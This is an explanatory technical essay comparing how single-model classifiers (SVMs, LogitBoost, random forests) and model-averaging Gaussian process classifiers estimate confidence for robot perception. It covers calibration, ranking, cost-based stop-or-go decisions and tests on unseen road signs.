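# Confidence estimates for robot classifiers: predictive variance compared with single-model outputs

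## What a robot needs from a classifier's confidence

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a patch of a camera image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Robots use classifiers to spot pedestrians, tell road signs apart and label maps. Engineers train a classifier by fitting it to examples whose classes people have already marked. Most classifiers also output a probability for each class, and the probability of the chosen class is the classifier's confidence. A robot has to act on the classifier's choice, so it matters how reliable that confidence is.

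Many training methods keep only the model that best fits the examples, producing a single-model classifier. Model averaging instead combines the predictions of all the models that the examples leave plausible. In 2013, Grimmett, Paul and colleagues at Oxford argued in *Knowing When We Don't Know* that averaging gives robots better confidence estimates. As an illustration, they ran five detectors on an image window containing a traffic light, and all five wrongly labelled it as background. The two Gaussian process classifiers, which average over models, gave this label with marked uncertainty. The two support vector machines and a boosted classifier, LogitBoost, which each predict from a single model, gave it with high confidence.

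A car that acted on a confident "background" would drive on, while one with an uncertain output could slow down, take another image or ask a human operator. The example isolates the issue well because the detectors made the same mistake and differed only in confidence, but one hand-picked window doesn't show how often this happens.

### Precision and recall

Roboticists usually judge a detector by precision and recall. Precision is the share of its detections that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects it finds. If a street has 100 traffic lights and a detector marks 100 image windows, 90 of them correctly, its precision and recall are both 0.9. Grimmett and colleagues tested five detectors on 2,000 held-out windows from a drive through central Paris and measured precision between 0.963 and 0.982 and recall between 0.909 and 0.931. The two Gaussian process classifiers had the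 lowest recall, so someone choosing a detector by these figures would have had no reason to pick them.

Precision and recall depend only on the labels. A two-class detector normally picks whichever class has a probability above 0.5, so an output of 0.51 counts the same as an output of 0.999. Suppose detectors A and B label the same 100 windows and make the same ten mistakes, so their precision and recall are identical. A gives every answer a confidence of 0.99, while B gives 0.99 to its 90 right answers and 0.6 to its ten wrong ones. A robot using B can set aside every answer below 0.7 and act on the rest without error, but it can't do this with A because the right and wrong answers have the same confidence.

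So confidence needs its own standards. Discussions of it often conflate three properties: calibration on familiar data, higher confidence in right answers than in wrong ones, and greater uncertainty on unfamiliar data. A classifier can have any one of these properties without the other two.

### Calibration

When a calibrated forecaster gives a 60% chance of rain, it rains 60% of the time, to use the example from *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025). A classifier is calibrated if, among all inputs that receive confidence *t*, the share of correct answers is *t*, for every *t* from 0 to 1 (Rabanser and Papernot, *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, 2025). The usual measure of departure from this is the expected calibration error. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence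 and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Detector A has a calibration error of 0.09 because it attaches 0.99 to answers that are right 90% of the time. A detector C that made the same ten mistakes but attached 0.9 to every answer would have a calibration error of zero, but its confidence would not help the robot find the mistakes.

A detector that ignores its input can still be perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 of 1,000 windows contain a pedestrian, and the detector outputs a pedestrian probability of 0.1 for every window. That probability matches the actual frequency, but the detector never finds a pedestrian. *Evaluating Posterior Probabilities* (2024) uses a classifier of this kind to argue against judging probabilities by calibration measures. On a finite test set, such measures can even favour this classifier. According to *A Perfectly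 Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025), always predicting the base rate (the overall frequency of the class) scores at least as well as an honest forecast on all the calibration measures then known.

What the constant detector lacks is sharpness, the degree to which its outputs separate cases with different outcomes. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives an exact decomposition for the mean squared error of a probability:

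squared error = variance of the outcome − sharpness + miscalibration

If one window in ten contains a pedestrian, the outcome's variance is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, which is also the squared error of the constant detector that assigns 0.1 to every window. A second detector assigns 0.82 to 100 windows, 82 of which contain a pedestrian, and 0.02 to the other 900, 18 of which do. It is also perfectly calibrated, but its sharpness is 0.1 × 0.72² + 0.9 × 0.08² = 0.0576, so its squared error is only 0.09 − 0.0576 = 0.0324.

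### Ranking

Detector B shows the opposite combination. Its calibration is poor, since none of its answers at 0.6 is right, but a cut-off at 0.7 removes every mistake. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, treat calibration and ranking as independent requirements. They add that a cut-off needs only the ranking. Engineers can choose the cut-off on held-out data to meet a target, such as filtering out 20% of cases or leaving at most 5% errors, without reading the scores as probabilities.

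Engineers can often fix poor calibration after training by recalibration, which means fitting a correction from scores to probabilities on held-out data. But a correction that preserves the order of the scores cannot improve the ranking. As Rabanser and Papernot point out, a robot that accepts a fixed share of inputs accepts the same ones before and after the correction. If a robot needed only calibration on familiar data, a recalibrated single-model classifier might well be enough, and the extra computation of averaging would be hard to justify. To justify that computation, averaging mainly has to improve the ranking or the confidence estimates on unfamiliar data.

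The Oxford group uses "introspective capacity" to mean a classifier's tendency to be confident when right and uncertain when wrong. In the longer 2016 version, *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception*, Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues equate this with giving appropriate probabilities, so that mistakes come only with high uncertainty. This conflates calibration with ranking. A perfectly calibrated classifier still makes confident mistakes, because 100 of every 10,000 answers it gives at confidence 0.99 are wrong.

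### Unfamiliar data

Researchers mostly measure calibration and ranking on test data from the same source as the training data. The standard theory assumes that a classifier's operating data will also come from that source, with each input independent of the others. Robots violate this assumption because they move through a changing world for months. The same parked car looks different in rain, at dusk or from a new angle, and Grimmett and colleagues argue that no training set can fully represent what a robot will encounter. The background class is a particular difficulty for detectors. In a traffic light detector, it has to represent everything that is not a traffic light, but engineers fill it with patches from the streets they filmed.

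Distribution shift is a difference between the data a classifier learned from and the data it receives in use. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, give the example of a self-driving car that learned on San Francisco's roads and then encounters snow in Boston. Jaeger and colleagues separate shifts that change how known classes look, such as image corruption or an unfamiliar breed of a known animal, from shifts that introduce a class absent from training. A classifier has no correct output for an unseen class, yet its probabilities must still sum to one over the classes it has. In another of Rudner and Toner's examples, a handwritten-digit classifier has no output for a bug splattered across the page. It can come closest to "none of these" by giving every digit the same probability.

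Good test results on familiar data do not show that a classifier's confidence will be reliable on unfamiliar data. Suppose a car-or-pedestrian classifier is well calibrated and ranks its answers well on 1,000 test images, and is then given 50 images of horses. If it labels each horse a car with confidence 0.99, it is wrong every time, and the 1,000 earlier results could not have revealed the problem. Milder shifts can also make confidence less useful. When Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs, confidence became a steadily worse guide to which answers to accept.

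A robot can have two different reasons to withhold an answer, which Ruggieri and Pugnana (2025) call ambiguity and novelty in *Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know*. An ambiguous input lies close to the boundary between classes, like a dim shape that could be a lamp or a reflection. A novel input lies far from anything in the training data, like a horse when the classifier was trained on nothing similar.

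Jaeger and colleagues, however, object to judging confidence by how well it flags outliers, because a classifier may get an unusual image right and its user wants to know about its mistakes. A robot that became uncertain on every new street would hardly move. Its uncertainty should rise where unfamiliarity makes error more likely. Grimmett and colleagues start from the intuition that distance from the training data is a fair guide to where this happens. That is plausible, but it depends on how the classifier measures distance.

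### Normalised entropy

To put the uncertainty of different classifiers on one scale, Grimmett and colleagues use normalised entropy. Entropy measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread, and dividing it by its largest possible value gives a number from 0 (certain) to 1 (all classes equally likely). For two classes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, the formula is

H = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*)

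For two classes, if the classifier gives one class probability *p*, the entropy in bits is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 at *p* = 0.5. It is 0.1368 + 0.3322, or about 0.47, at *p* = 0.9, and 0.0144 + 0.0664, or about 0.08, at *p* = 0.99. Entropy is far from linear in *p*, so a classifier that is 90% sure still has an entropy near the middle of the range from 0 to 1.

With two classes, normalised entropy always falls as confidence rises, so both rank inputs by certainty in the same order. With many classes, entropy is more informative because it reflects all the probabilities and not just the largest. In either case it cannot separate ambiguity from novelty, because both can produce the same even split. A high value is also not a merit in itself, since a detector that output 0.5 for everything would score 1 on every input, whether its answer was right or wrong. This caution applies to the Paris results, where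 the Gaussian process classifiers were less certain than the other detectors about their mistakes, but also about many correct answers.

### The stop-or-go rule

How much that trade is worth depends on what mistakes cost. Grimmett and colleagues consider a vehicle with two actions, stop and go, and a path that is either blocked or clear. Let *q* be the probability of an obstacle. Correct actions cost nothing, a needless stop costs 1, and driving on when there is an obstacle costs *K*. The expected cost of an action is the cost of its mistake times the probability of that mistake:

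expected cost of going = *K* × *q*

expected cost of stopping = 1 × (1 − *q*)

Going has the lower expected loss when *Kq* < 1 − *q*. Adding *q* to both sides gives (*K* + 1)*q* < 1, so the robot should go only when *q* is below 1/(*K* + 1). If a missed obstacle and a needless stop are equally bad, the cut-off is 0.5. If a missed obstacle is three times as bad, the cut-off is 0.25, and at 99 times it is 0.01. According to the paper, an unnecessary emergency stop by a driver-assistance system may be worse than a missed chance to brake when the driver is still in control. If *K* is one third, the system should brake only when *q* exceeds 0.75.

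Under this rule, a confident mistake is worse than an uncertain one. Suppose *K* is 99 and a detector puts the probability of a traffic light at 0.3. The label "background" is wrong, but the car still stops. If the detector puts the probability at 0.001, the car drives through, and raising the penalty changes nothing until *K* reaches 999.

The rule also uses the value of *q* directly, so correct ranking is not enough unless engineers find a separate cut-off on held-out data for each set of costs. Grimmett and colleagues prefer to set the costs directly and let the rule choose the action, arguing that costs are usually easier to state than a probability threshold. This requires probabilities that are both calibrated and sharp. With the constant detector that outputs 0.1 for every window, the robot would always go when *K* is below 9 and always stop when *K* is above 9. *A Unifying Perspective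 on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) observes that more refined rain forecasts let people fit their decisions to what they have at stake.

According to the Oxford group, an introspective classifier makes most of its mistakes near *q* = 0.5, where the robot stops if *K* is high. The robot stops for an obstacle misclassified as clear whenever *q* is above 1/(*K* + 1), even if it isn't near 0.5. But every clear path with *q* above that threshold also causes a needless stop, so experiments are needed to show whether a cautious classifier lowers the total cost.

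A robot may also be able to defer, by gathering more data or asking a person. If deferring incurs a loss of *r*, it is the best choice when both *Kq* and 1 − *q* exceed *r*. With *K* = 9 and *r* = 0.2, the robot should go when *q* is below about 0.02, stop when it is above 0.8, and defer in between. The robot may not have time to defer, and Ruggieri and Pugnana list collision detection in cars among the tasks where abstaining would do harm. Where deferral is possible, the robot's stated confidence can justify a decision to stop or to ask. It also bears on whether the robot is accountable, which here means that people can check that confidence against what then happened.

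## How single-model and model-averaging classifiers compute a probability

Training data seldom determine a single model. For example, if photographs of two road signs form two well-separated clusters of points, many straight lines can separate them without error, and any of these lines could be the classifier. The lines classify points inside either cluster the same way, but they diverge with distance and so classify points further away differently. A single-model classifier uses one line, while a model-averaging classifier averages the predictions of all of them. In theory, the two classifiers' confidence should differ most on unfamiliar inputs.

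### The two approximations

Let *x* be a new input and *y* its class. By the rules of probability, the prediction that the training data support is an average over every model *m* in the chosen family:

p(*y* | data, *x*) = sum over *m* of p(*y* | *m*, *x*) × p(*m* | data)

The last factor is the weight of each model, which is its probability given the training data. Grimmett and colleagues distinguish two ways of approximating this prediction:

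single model: p(*y* | data, *x*) ≈ p(*y* | *m̃*, *x*)

all models: p(*y* | data, *x*) ≈ p(*y* | *M*, *x*)

Here *m̃* is the one model that training selects, and *M* is the whole family with its weights.

Suppose four lines are plausible given the data, with weights 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. For an input inside a cluster, all four lines might give the first class a probability of 0.97, so both classifiers output 0.97. For an input far from the clusters, the four probabilities might be 0.99, 0.9, 0.3 and 0.05. The single-model classifier uses the line with the largest weight and outputs 0.99. The model-averaging classifier outputs the weighted average, 0.396 + 0.27 + 0.06 + 0.005, or about 0.73. Both classifiers choose the first class, but only the average reflects the disagreement among the lines.

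The single-model approximation assumes that *m̃* remains the best model for every later input. Grimmett and colleagues point out that *m̃* often stops being the best model under distribution shift.

### Support vector machines and Platt's sigmoid

A support vector machine (SVM) computes a score for a new input *x* by comparing it with the training examples:

*f*(*x*) = sum over *i* of *αᵢ* *yᵢ* *k*(*xᵢ*, *x*) + *w*₀

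Each *xᵢ* is a training example and *yᵢ* is its class, written as +1 or −1. The kernel *k* measures how similar two inputs are, and the bias *w*₀ is a constant fitted in training. The weights *αᵢ* are zero except for the support vectors, the examples that determine the boundary. Training finds the boundary with the widest margin between the classes. This optimisation problem is convex, so any local optimum is also a global optimum.

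Grimmett and colleagues use two kernels. The linear kernel, the dot product of two inputs plus a constant, produces a straight boundary. The squared-exponential kernel, which SVM users call the radial basis function, is exp(−*d*²/(2*ℓ*²)), where *d* is the distance between the inputs and *ℓ* is a length scale. It equals 1 for identical inputs, 0.61 for inputs one length scale apart and 0.01 for inputs three length scales apart.

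The score *f* can be any real number, so it needs a conversion before a robot can use it as a probability. Platt's method fits an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the scores of examples held out from training:

p(*y* = +1 | *x*) = 1 / (1 + exp(*A f*(*x*) + *B*))

With *A* = −2 and *B* = 0, a score of 0.5 becomes a probability of 0.73 and a score of 2 becomes 0.98. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, *A* and *B*, and one input, the score *f*. Two images with the same score therefore get the same probability, even if one resembles hundreds of training examples and the other resembles none.

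Fitting the curve well also requires enough held-out mistakes. Kuss and Rasmussen (2005), in *Assessing Approximate Inference for Binary Gaussian Process Classification*, trained classifiers to predict the sex of 200 crabs from seven measurements. An SVM with Platt's sigmoid and a Gaussian process classifier both misclassified 2% of the crabs. The researchers also measured how many bits of information the probabilities carried about the true class, beyond what the class frequencies alone provide. The Gaussian process classifier scored 0.908 bits. The SVM scored only 0.047 because it predicted the wrong sex for some crabs with great certainty. Kuss and Rasmussen explain that the fitted curve can be poor when the held-out data contain too few errors, so a classifier can give badly wrong probabilities because it rarely errs.

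### LogitBoost

LogitBoost adds together many small decision trees, 500 in the experiments of Grimmett and colleagues. It trains them in sequence, giving more weight to examples that the earlier trees handled badly. The weighted sum of their outputs is the score *f*, and the probability is

p(*y* = +1 | *x*) = exp(*f*) / (exp(*f*) + exp(−*f*))

Dividing the numerator and denominator by exp(*f*) gives 1/(1 + exp(−2*f*)). This is Platt's sigmoid with *A* = −2 and *B* = 0, so the probability again depends only on the score.

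A sum of 500 trees counts as a single model because each tree corrects the total so far, and together they define one boundary. Removing half of the trees would leave an unfinished classifier, whereas removing half the lines in the earlier example would leave a rougher average. LogitBoost approaches the maximum likelihood solution as its training data grow, but this does not help in the region where a finite training set has no examples.

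### Random forests

A random forest also combines trees, but it trains each one separately. In the Oxford experiments, each of the 500 trees used a random part of the training data and a random selection of about 14 of the 200 features (the square root of the total). The forest's probability for a class is the share of trees that vote for it. If 450 trees vote "background", the probability of background is 0.9.

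Grimmett and colleagues place the forest between the two approximations. Its 500 trees are like samples from the set of plausible boundaries, but they all have the same weight, while full averaging weights each model by its probability. They expect the forest to represent uncertainty better than an SVM or LogitBoost, and suggest that weighting the trees more sensitively might improve it.

The arithmetic of voting has two further consequences. First, the smallest nonzero obstacle probability that 500 trees can give is 0.002. When *K*, the cost of hitting an obstacle relative to a needless stop, exceeds 499, a robot will stop if even one tree votes "obstacle". If no tree does, the probability is exactly zero and no value of *K* will stop the robot. Second, a vote doesn't record how uncertain each tree is. If an image has a 40% chance of showing an obstacle and every tree estimates that chance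 correctly, all 500 vote "clear" and the forest gives an obstacle probability of zero. Vote shares measure disagreement between trees, which is only one source of uncertainty. In the Oxford tests, however, the forest tended to be underconfident, so this extreme case wasn't typical.

### The Gaussian process classifier

A Gaussian process classifier (GPC) uses a probability distribution over latent functions, each of which assigns a score to every possible input. Before training, the mean score is zero for every input, so both classes have probability 0.5. The kernel sets how strongly the scores of two inputs vary together. With a squared-exponential kernel, nearby inputs have similar scores and distant inputs have almost unrelated ones.

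Each training label then shifts weight between functions. If an image shows an obstacle, functions with a positive score for that image gain weight and functions with a negative score lose it. To classify a new input, the GPC takes two steps:

1. It combines all the reweighted functions to obtain a distribution for the new input's latent score, with a mean *μ* and a variance *v*. This *v* is the predictive variance.
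2. It converts every possible score into a probability with a sigmoid and averages the results, weighting each score by how plausible it is.

Platt's method has no counterpart to *v*. It converts one score and stops there.

The first step has no exact solution, because the labels turn the initially Gaussian distribution into a skewed one. The Oxford group uses expectation propagation, which replaces the effect of each label with a Gaussian factor. For each training example, the algorithm removes that example's factor from the current approximation, multiplies what remains by the label's exact effect, and computes the mean and variance of the result. It then resets the factor so that the updated approximation has the same mean and variance. It cycles through the examples until the factors stop changing. Kuss and Rasmussen could not prove that the algorithm always converges in a GPC, but they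 never saw it fail to.

The choice of approximation can make a model-averaging classifier much less confident than the data justify. *Bayesian Classification With Gaussian Processes* (Williams and Barber, 1998) used Laplace's method, which places a Gaussian at the peak of the skewed distribution. Kuss and Rasmussen showed that the peak stays close to zero while most of the probability lies further out, so Laplace's method makes predictions too cautious. For one handwritten digit, it gave a class a probability of about 18%, while expectation propagation gave less than 0.1%. A slow simulation that becomes exact in long runs agreed with expectation propagation. If that class were "obstacle" and *K* were 9, a robot using Laplace's method would stop, while one using expectation propagation would continue.

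The second step has a simple solution if the sigmoid is the cumulative Gaussian Φ, where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. Triebel, Grimmett and colleagues, in *Driven Learning for Driving*, use this sigmoid. Let *Z* be a standard normal variable and let the latent score *f* have mean *μ* and variance *v*. The average of Φ(*f*) is the probability that *Z* − *f* is below zero. Since *Z* − *f* has mean −*μ* and variance 1 + *v*,

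p(*y* = +1 | *x*) = Φ(*μ* / √(1 + *v*))

A larger variance shrinks the fraction towards zero and the probability towards 0.5.

### The informative vector machine

A Gaussian process classifier (GPC) needs a lot of memory and computing time because it stores a covariance for every pair of training examples. With the 750 examples that the Oxford group used for traffic lights in 2016, the covariance matrix has 562,500 entries. Computing time grows with the cube of the number of examples, so twice as many examples take about eight times as long.

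The informative vector machine (IVM) reduces this cost by computing its approximation from a subset of the examples, the active set. It builds the set one example at a time, always adding the one that most reduces the entropy of the latent distribution. For a Gaussian with covariance matrix Σ, the reduction is

Δ*H* = ½ log |Σ before| − ½ log |Σ after|

where the vertical bars denote the determinant, a measure of the overall spread.

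As a simplification, a label can be treated as a measurement of the latent score with a noise variance of 1. If the score's variance is *v* before the measurement, the entropy falls by ½ log₂(1 + *v*) bits. For *v* = 8, the entropy falls by 1.58 bits and the variance falls to 8/9. Labelling a near-duplicate of the same image would then reduce the entropy by only ½ log₂(1 + 8/9), or 0.46 bits. The rule therefore selects examples about which the current approximation is still uncertain, rather than near-duplicates of labelled ones.

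Grimmett and colleagues stop adding points when the active set contains 40% of the training data. For the 750 traffic light examples, this gives 300 active points and 90,000 covariances among them. Triebel and colleagues use 20%, and training takes about 1.5 seconds on one processor core. To choose kernel settings such as the length scale, the program alternates between selecting the active set and refitting the settings. This is not guaranteed to converge, but a few rounds are usually enough.

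The IVM predicts with the same two steps as the GPC, so it still averages over models. But Grimmett and colleagues found that it became more confident in both its correct answers and its mistakes as they enlarged the active set. This fits the theory, since more data narrow the spread of plausible scores. It also means that some of an IVM's uncertainty comes from leaving out available examples.

### How variance changes an action but not a label

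The formula Φ(*μ*/√(1 + *v*)) lets us isolate the effect of predictive variance. For example, a detector whose latent score for "obstacle" has a mean of −2 gives the label "clear". With *K* = 9, the stop-or-go rule lets the robot go only if the obstacle probability is below 0.1.

| Predictive variance | Obstacle probability | Label | Expected cost of going | Expected cost of stopping | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
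| 0 | 0.023 | clear | 0.20 | 0.98 | go |
| 1 | 0.079 | clear | 0.71 | 0.92 | go |
| 3 | 0.159 | clear | 1.43 | 0.84 | stop |
| 8 | 0.252 | clear | 2.27 | 0.75 | stop |
| 24 | 0.345 | clear | 3.10 | 0.66 | stop |

The robot's action changes at a variance of about 1.44, but the label doesn't depend on the variance. √(1 + *v*) is always positive, so the probability is above 0.5 exactly when the mean is above zero. Precision and recall are calculated from labels, so they are the same whether the robot drives on or stops.

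Greater variance moves a robot towards the action that does less harm if it is wrong, which is not always stopping. For example, the driver-assistance system with *K* = ⅓ brakes only when the probability of an obstacle is above 0.75. If the mean score is +2, the system brakes at zero variance, where the probability is 0.977, but not at a variance of 8, where the probability is 0.7475.

The same formula shows that averaging can improve on a recalibrated single model only if the variance differs between inputs. If every input had a variance of 8, for example, the probability would always be Φ(*μ*/3). This is a sigmoid of the mean score with a gentler slope, and Platt's method can produce nearly the same curve by adjusting *A*.

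Suppose half the inputs with a mean score of −2 have zero variance and half have a variance of 8, and that the resulting obstacle probabilities, 0.023 and 0.252, are correct. A classifier that uses only the mean score can at best assign all these inputs the average probability, 0.138. It is then calibrated, but at *K* = 9 the robot stops every time, with an average loss of 0.86. If the classifier also uses the variance, the robot goes when the variance is zero and stops when it is 8, and the average loss falls to 0.48. The entire gain depends on how well the variance identifies the risky inputs.

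### Behaviour far from the training data

Predictive variance is supposed to be most useful for inputs unlike anything in the training set. The limits below describe what each classifier does as an input moves ever further from the training data. They are derived from the formulas above, not measured.

| Classifier | Score far from the data | Probability far from the data |
|---|---|---|
| GPC, squared-exponential kernel | mean returns to 0 | 0.5 |
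| GPC, linear kernel | mean and spread grow together | a constant for each direction, possibly close to 0 or 1 |
| SVM, squared-exponential kernel | returns to the bias *w*₀ | the same constant in every direction |
| SVM, linear kernel | grows without limit | 0 or 1 |
| LogitBoost and random forest | stops changing | a constant for each direction |

In a GPC with a squared-exponential kernel, all the kernel values approach zero far from every training example. The mean score is a weighted sum of these values, so it also approaches zero, while the variance returns to its value before training. The probability is then Φ(0) = 0.5, which is the response the Oxford group wants for an unseen class.

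This limit comes from the mean returning to zero, rather than from the variance. Once the mean is zero, the formula gives 0.5 for any variance, and a single latent function that returned to zero would also give 0.5. Grimmett and colleagues attribute the GPC's caution to its treatment of predictive variance, but for this kernel that explanation holds mainly at intermediate distances. Suppose a cluster of training examples acts as one point whose latent score has a mean of 4 and a variance of 1, and the variance before training is 16. One length scale away, the mean score alone would give a probability of 0.99, and averaging reduces it to 0.76. At two length scales, the figures are 0.71 and 0.55. At three, both are within 0.02 of 0.5.

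The size of this effect depends on the variance before training. The kernels used by Kuss and Rasmussen and by Triebel and colleagues include this variance as an adjustable setting. The kernel formula in the 2016 paper has no such setting and, taken literally, caps the variance at 1. Averaging could then divide the mean score by at most √2, so nearly all the caution in the probabilities would come from the mean score.

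A GPC with a linear kernel corresponds to a family of straight boundaries with uncertain slopes. As an input moves away in a fixed direction, the mean and standard deviation of its score both grow in proportion to the distance, so their ratio approaches a constant, and so does the probability.

Suppose the mean obstacle score falls by 1 for each unit of distance and the standard deviation rises by 0.5. The obstacle probability is 0.079 at a distance of 2 and 0.025 at a distance of 10, and it never falls below Φ(−2) = 0.023. Because of this floor, a robot will stop at any distance once *K* exceeds about 43. If the standard deviation rises by only 0.25 per unit, the floor is Φ(−4), or about 0.00003, and *K* would have to exceed 31,000. Averaging limits the confidence in this case, but the limit may be far too high to help. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*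 (2020) has a related theorem showing that, for a linear classifier on top of a fixed neural network, the Gaussian distribution over the weights controls confidence far from the data.

For an **SVM with a squared-exponential kernel**, the kernel values again approach zero far from the training data, leaving only the bias *w*₀. The probability therefore approaches 1/(1 + exp(*A w*₀ + *B*)) for every distant input. With *A* = −2 and *B* = 0, a bias of −0.2 gives an obstacle probability of 0.40, while a bias of −1.5 gives 0.05. Training fits these constants to familiar data, so there is no reason to expect them to suit unfamiliar objects. A shared limiting probability would also explain why, in the 2013 tests, this SVM's uncertainty about some unseen road signs fell within a very narrow band.

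*Open-Set Support Vector Machines* (2016) proves that the region in which such an SVM chooses the positive class is bounded if and only if the bias is negative, and proposes a training method that forces the bias to be negative. A bounded region suits a system that must avoid identifying a stranger as a known person. But it would be dangerous for a robot whose positive class is "obstacle", because the robot would classify every sufficiently unfamiliar object as background.

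A linear SVM's score grows with distance in almost every direction and nothing offsets the growth, so its probability approaches 0 or 1. Its obstacle probability is still falling at a distance where that of the linear GPC in the example has reached its minimum. For any *K*, the robot drives on beyond some distance.

LogitBoost and random forests both combine decision trees, which compare one feature at a time with a threshold. Once an input is past the last threshold in some direction, moving it further that way changes no tree's output, so the combined output stays fixed. A random forest combines its trees by a vote, which may be split or unanimous. LogitBoost adds up many terms, and the sum can be large enough to put the probability very near 0 or 1. Averaging over trees therefore restores uncertainty far from the data only if the outermost parts of the trees disagree.

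These limits apply only if inputs can get that far away. In the road sign and traffic light experiments, each of the 200 features is a normalised cross-correlation between the image and a small template. Each feature therefore lies between −1 and 1, so no two images can be more than about 28 units apart. Whether that is far for a squared-exponential kernel depends on the fitted length scale, and a linear classifier may never get near its limit. The table therefore shows only tendencies, and their strength on real images has to be tested.

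### What averaging cannot guarantee

Averaging over models produces calibrated probabilities if the true latent function behaves like a draw from the classifier's prior distribution and the labels follow the assumed sigmoid. Street scenes may not meet these conditions. If they don't, the classifier averages over the wrong models, and its probabilities can be as misleading as those of a single model.

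In a synthetic problem from Kuss and Rasmussen, each input is one number. Examples of class 1 cluster around −6 and 2, and examples of the other class cluster around 0. A linear classifier's probability for class 1 can only rise steadily or fall steadily along the line, so one of the two class 1 clusters gets a lower probability of being class 1 than the cluster at 0. Every linear model has this fault, so their average has it too. More data would make matters worse in one respect, because the weights would concentrate on a single linear model and the predictive variance would shrink towards zero. The variance measures only uncertainty about which linear model is best, not about whether a linear model suits the data.

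The GPCs in the Oxford experiments only partly average over models. They average over latent functions but use a single value for the kernel's length scale, the one that maximises a likelihood. Kuss and Rasmussen write that inference should in principle also cover such kernel settings, and Williams and Barber did integrate over them. The choice of length scale matters because it determines which inputs count as distant. Grimmett and colleagues report that changing the kernel or its settings produces very different behaviour. In many of their tests, the IVM outperformed the full GPC, which it approximates with less computation. They attribute this to better-chosen settings from a different software library.

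In theory, averaging has no large advantage over a well-fitted sigmoid on familiar data, and Kuss and Rasmussen's benchmarks are consistent with this. On six standard data sets, the GPC's probabilities were more informative than the SVM's on three, including the crabs, and less informative on the other three, where the SVM also made fewer errors. The SVM failed seriously only on the crabs, where there were too few mistakes to fit the sigmoid well.

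The most serious objection concerns unfamiliar data, where averaging should help most. A GPC gives uncertain predictions for inputs that its kernel places far from the training examples, but the kernel may place a new kind of object close to them. Engineers choose features and kernel settings to separate the classes they already have, so differences that matter only for other objects may hardly affect the kernel. In the earlier illustration with a cluster of mean score 4, an unseen sign 0.3 length scales from the cluster would get a probability of 0.98 for the wrong class. Its predictive variance would also be low, because the kernel would rate it as similar to many training images.

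Grimmett and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can guarantee that unseen classes will lie far from the training data in kernel space. One can only hope, they write, that a kernel that separates the training classes will also separate new ones. They also question whether distance in kernel space is a sound measure of uncertainty at all. Their classifiers assigned lower uncertainty to a speed limit sign than to the other unseen road signs, and Grimmett and colleagues suggest that this sign resembled one in the training set.

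A classifier can also use distance from the training data without averaging over models. *Towards Robust Pattern Recognition* (2020), a review, describes a method that draws a ball of fixed radius around each training example and treats everything outside the balls as "open space". Combined with extreme value theory, this gives an SVM whose scores account for distance from the training data. The SVM still has only one boundary, so averaging is not necessarily the cause when a classifier is less certain about distant inputs. It also shares the GPC's weakness, because it treats an unfamiliar object that falls inside one of the balls as familiar.

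## Tests on classes and scenes absent from training

We can't determine from the formulas alone whether a real unfamiliar object will lie far from the training data, so we need experiments with images. Grimmett and colleagues ran two types of experiment. In one, they trained classifiers on two kinds of road sign and tested them on other kinds. In the other, they trained detectors on a few hundred examples of traffic lights, pedestrians or cars and tested them on thousands of new image patches.

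### Unseen road signs

For the 2013 experiment, Grimmett and colleagues used a public German collection of more than 50,000 cropped photographs of 42 kinds of road sign. They arbitrarily chose two classes, "stop" and "lorries prohibited", and trained five classifiers to tell them apart: a GPC and an SVM with a squared-exponential kernel, a GPC and an SVM with a linear kernel, and LogitBoost. Using more than 200 feature templates barely improved the results.

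As a first check, the researchers trained on 400 images and tested on another 400 of the same two signs. All five classifiers had a precision of 1.000, and their recall ranged from 0.965 for LogitBoost to 0.995 for the squared-exponential SVM. With 200 test images per class, LogitBoost missed seven signs and the SVM missed one.

The researchers then retrained the classifiers on 800 images and tested them on 500 images of "roadworks ahead". A classifier trained only on "stop" and "lorries prohibited" must get all of these wrong, so only its confidence matters. The two GPCs had a higher mean normalised entropy than the other three classifiers. To check that this did not depend on a lucky choice of images or templates, the researchers repeated the test ten times for each of five unseen signs, with new templates and a new sample of training and test images each time.

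In 2016, Grimmett and colleagues repeated the experiment with forty runs per sign and added the IVM and the random forest. They trained on 400 images, half as many as before, and all seven classifiers separated the two familiar signs without error. The table gives each classifier's lowest and highest mean entropy among the five unseen signs, and the average over all five.

| Classifier | 2013 range | 2013 average | 2016 range | 2016 average |
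|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPC, squared-exponential | 0.26–0.80 | 0.56 | 0.55–0.93 | 0.72 |
| GPC, linear | 0.16–0.81 | 0.44 | 0.57–0.93 | 0.73 |
| IVM | not tested | not tested | 0.54–0.93 | 0.72 |
| Random forest | not tested | not tested | 0.39–0.90 | 0.69 |
| SVM, squared-exponential | 0.26–0.34 | 0.30 | 0.41–0.64 | 0.51 |
| SVM, linear | 0.04–0.64 | 0.30 | 0.18–0.71 | 0.47 |
| LogitBoost | 0.01–0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01–0.06 | 0.02 |

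An entropy of 0.80 corresponds to a confidence of about 0.76 in the wrong label, 0.31 to about 0.94, and 0.02 to about 0.998. In 2013, the squared-exponential SVM therefore typically assigned about 94% probability to one of its two training classes when shown an unfamiliar sign, and LogitBoost assigned nearly 100%. The squared-exponential GPC's confidence ranged from about 76% on its most uncertain sign to 96% on its least uncertain one.

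The 2016 results support averaging more consistently than the 2013 results. On all five signs, both GPCs and the IVM were more uncertain than both SVMs and LogitBoost. The three Gaussian process classifiers were also within 0.03 of one another on every sign, although one used a linear kernel.

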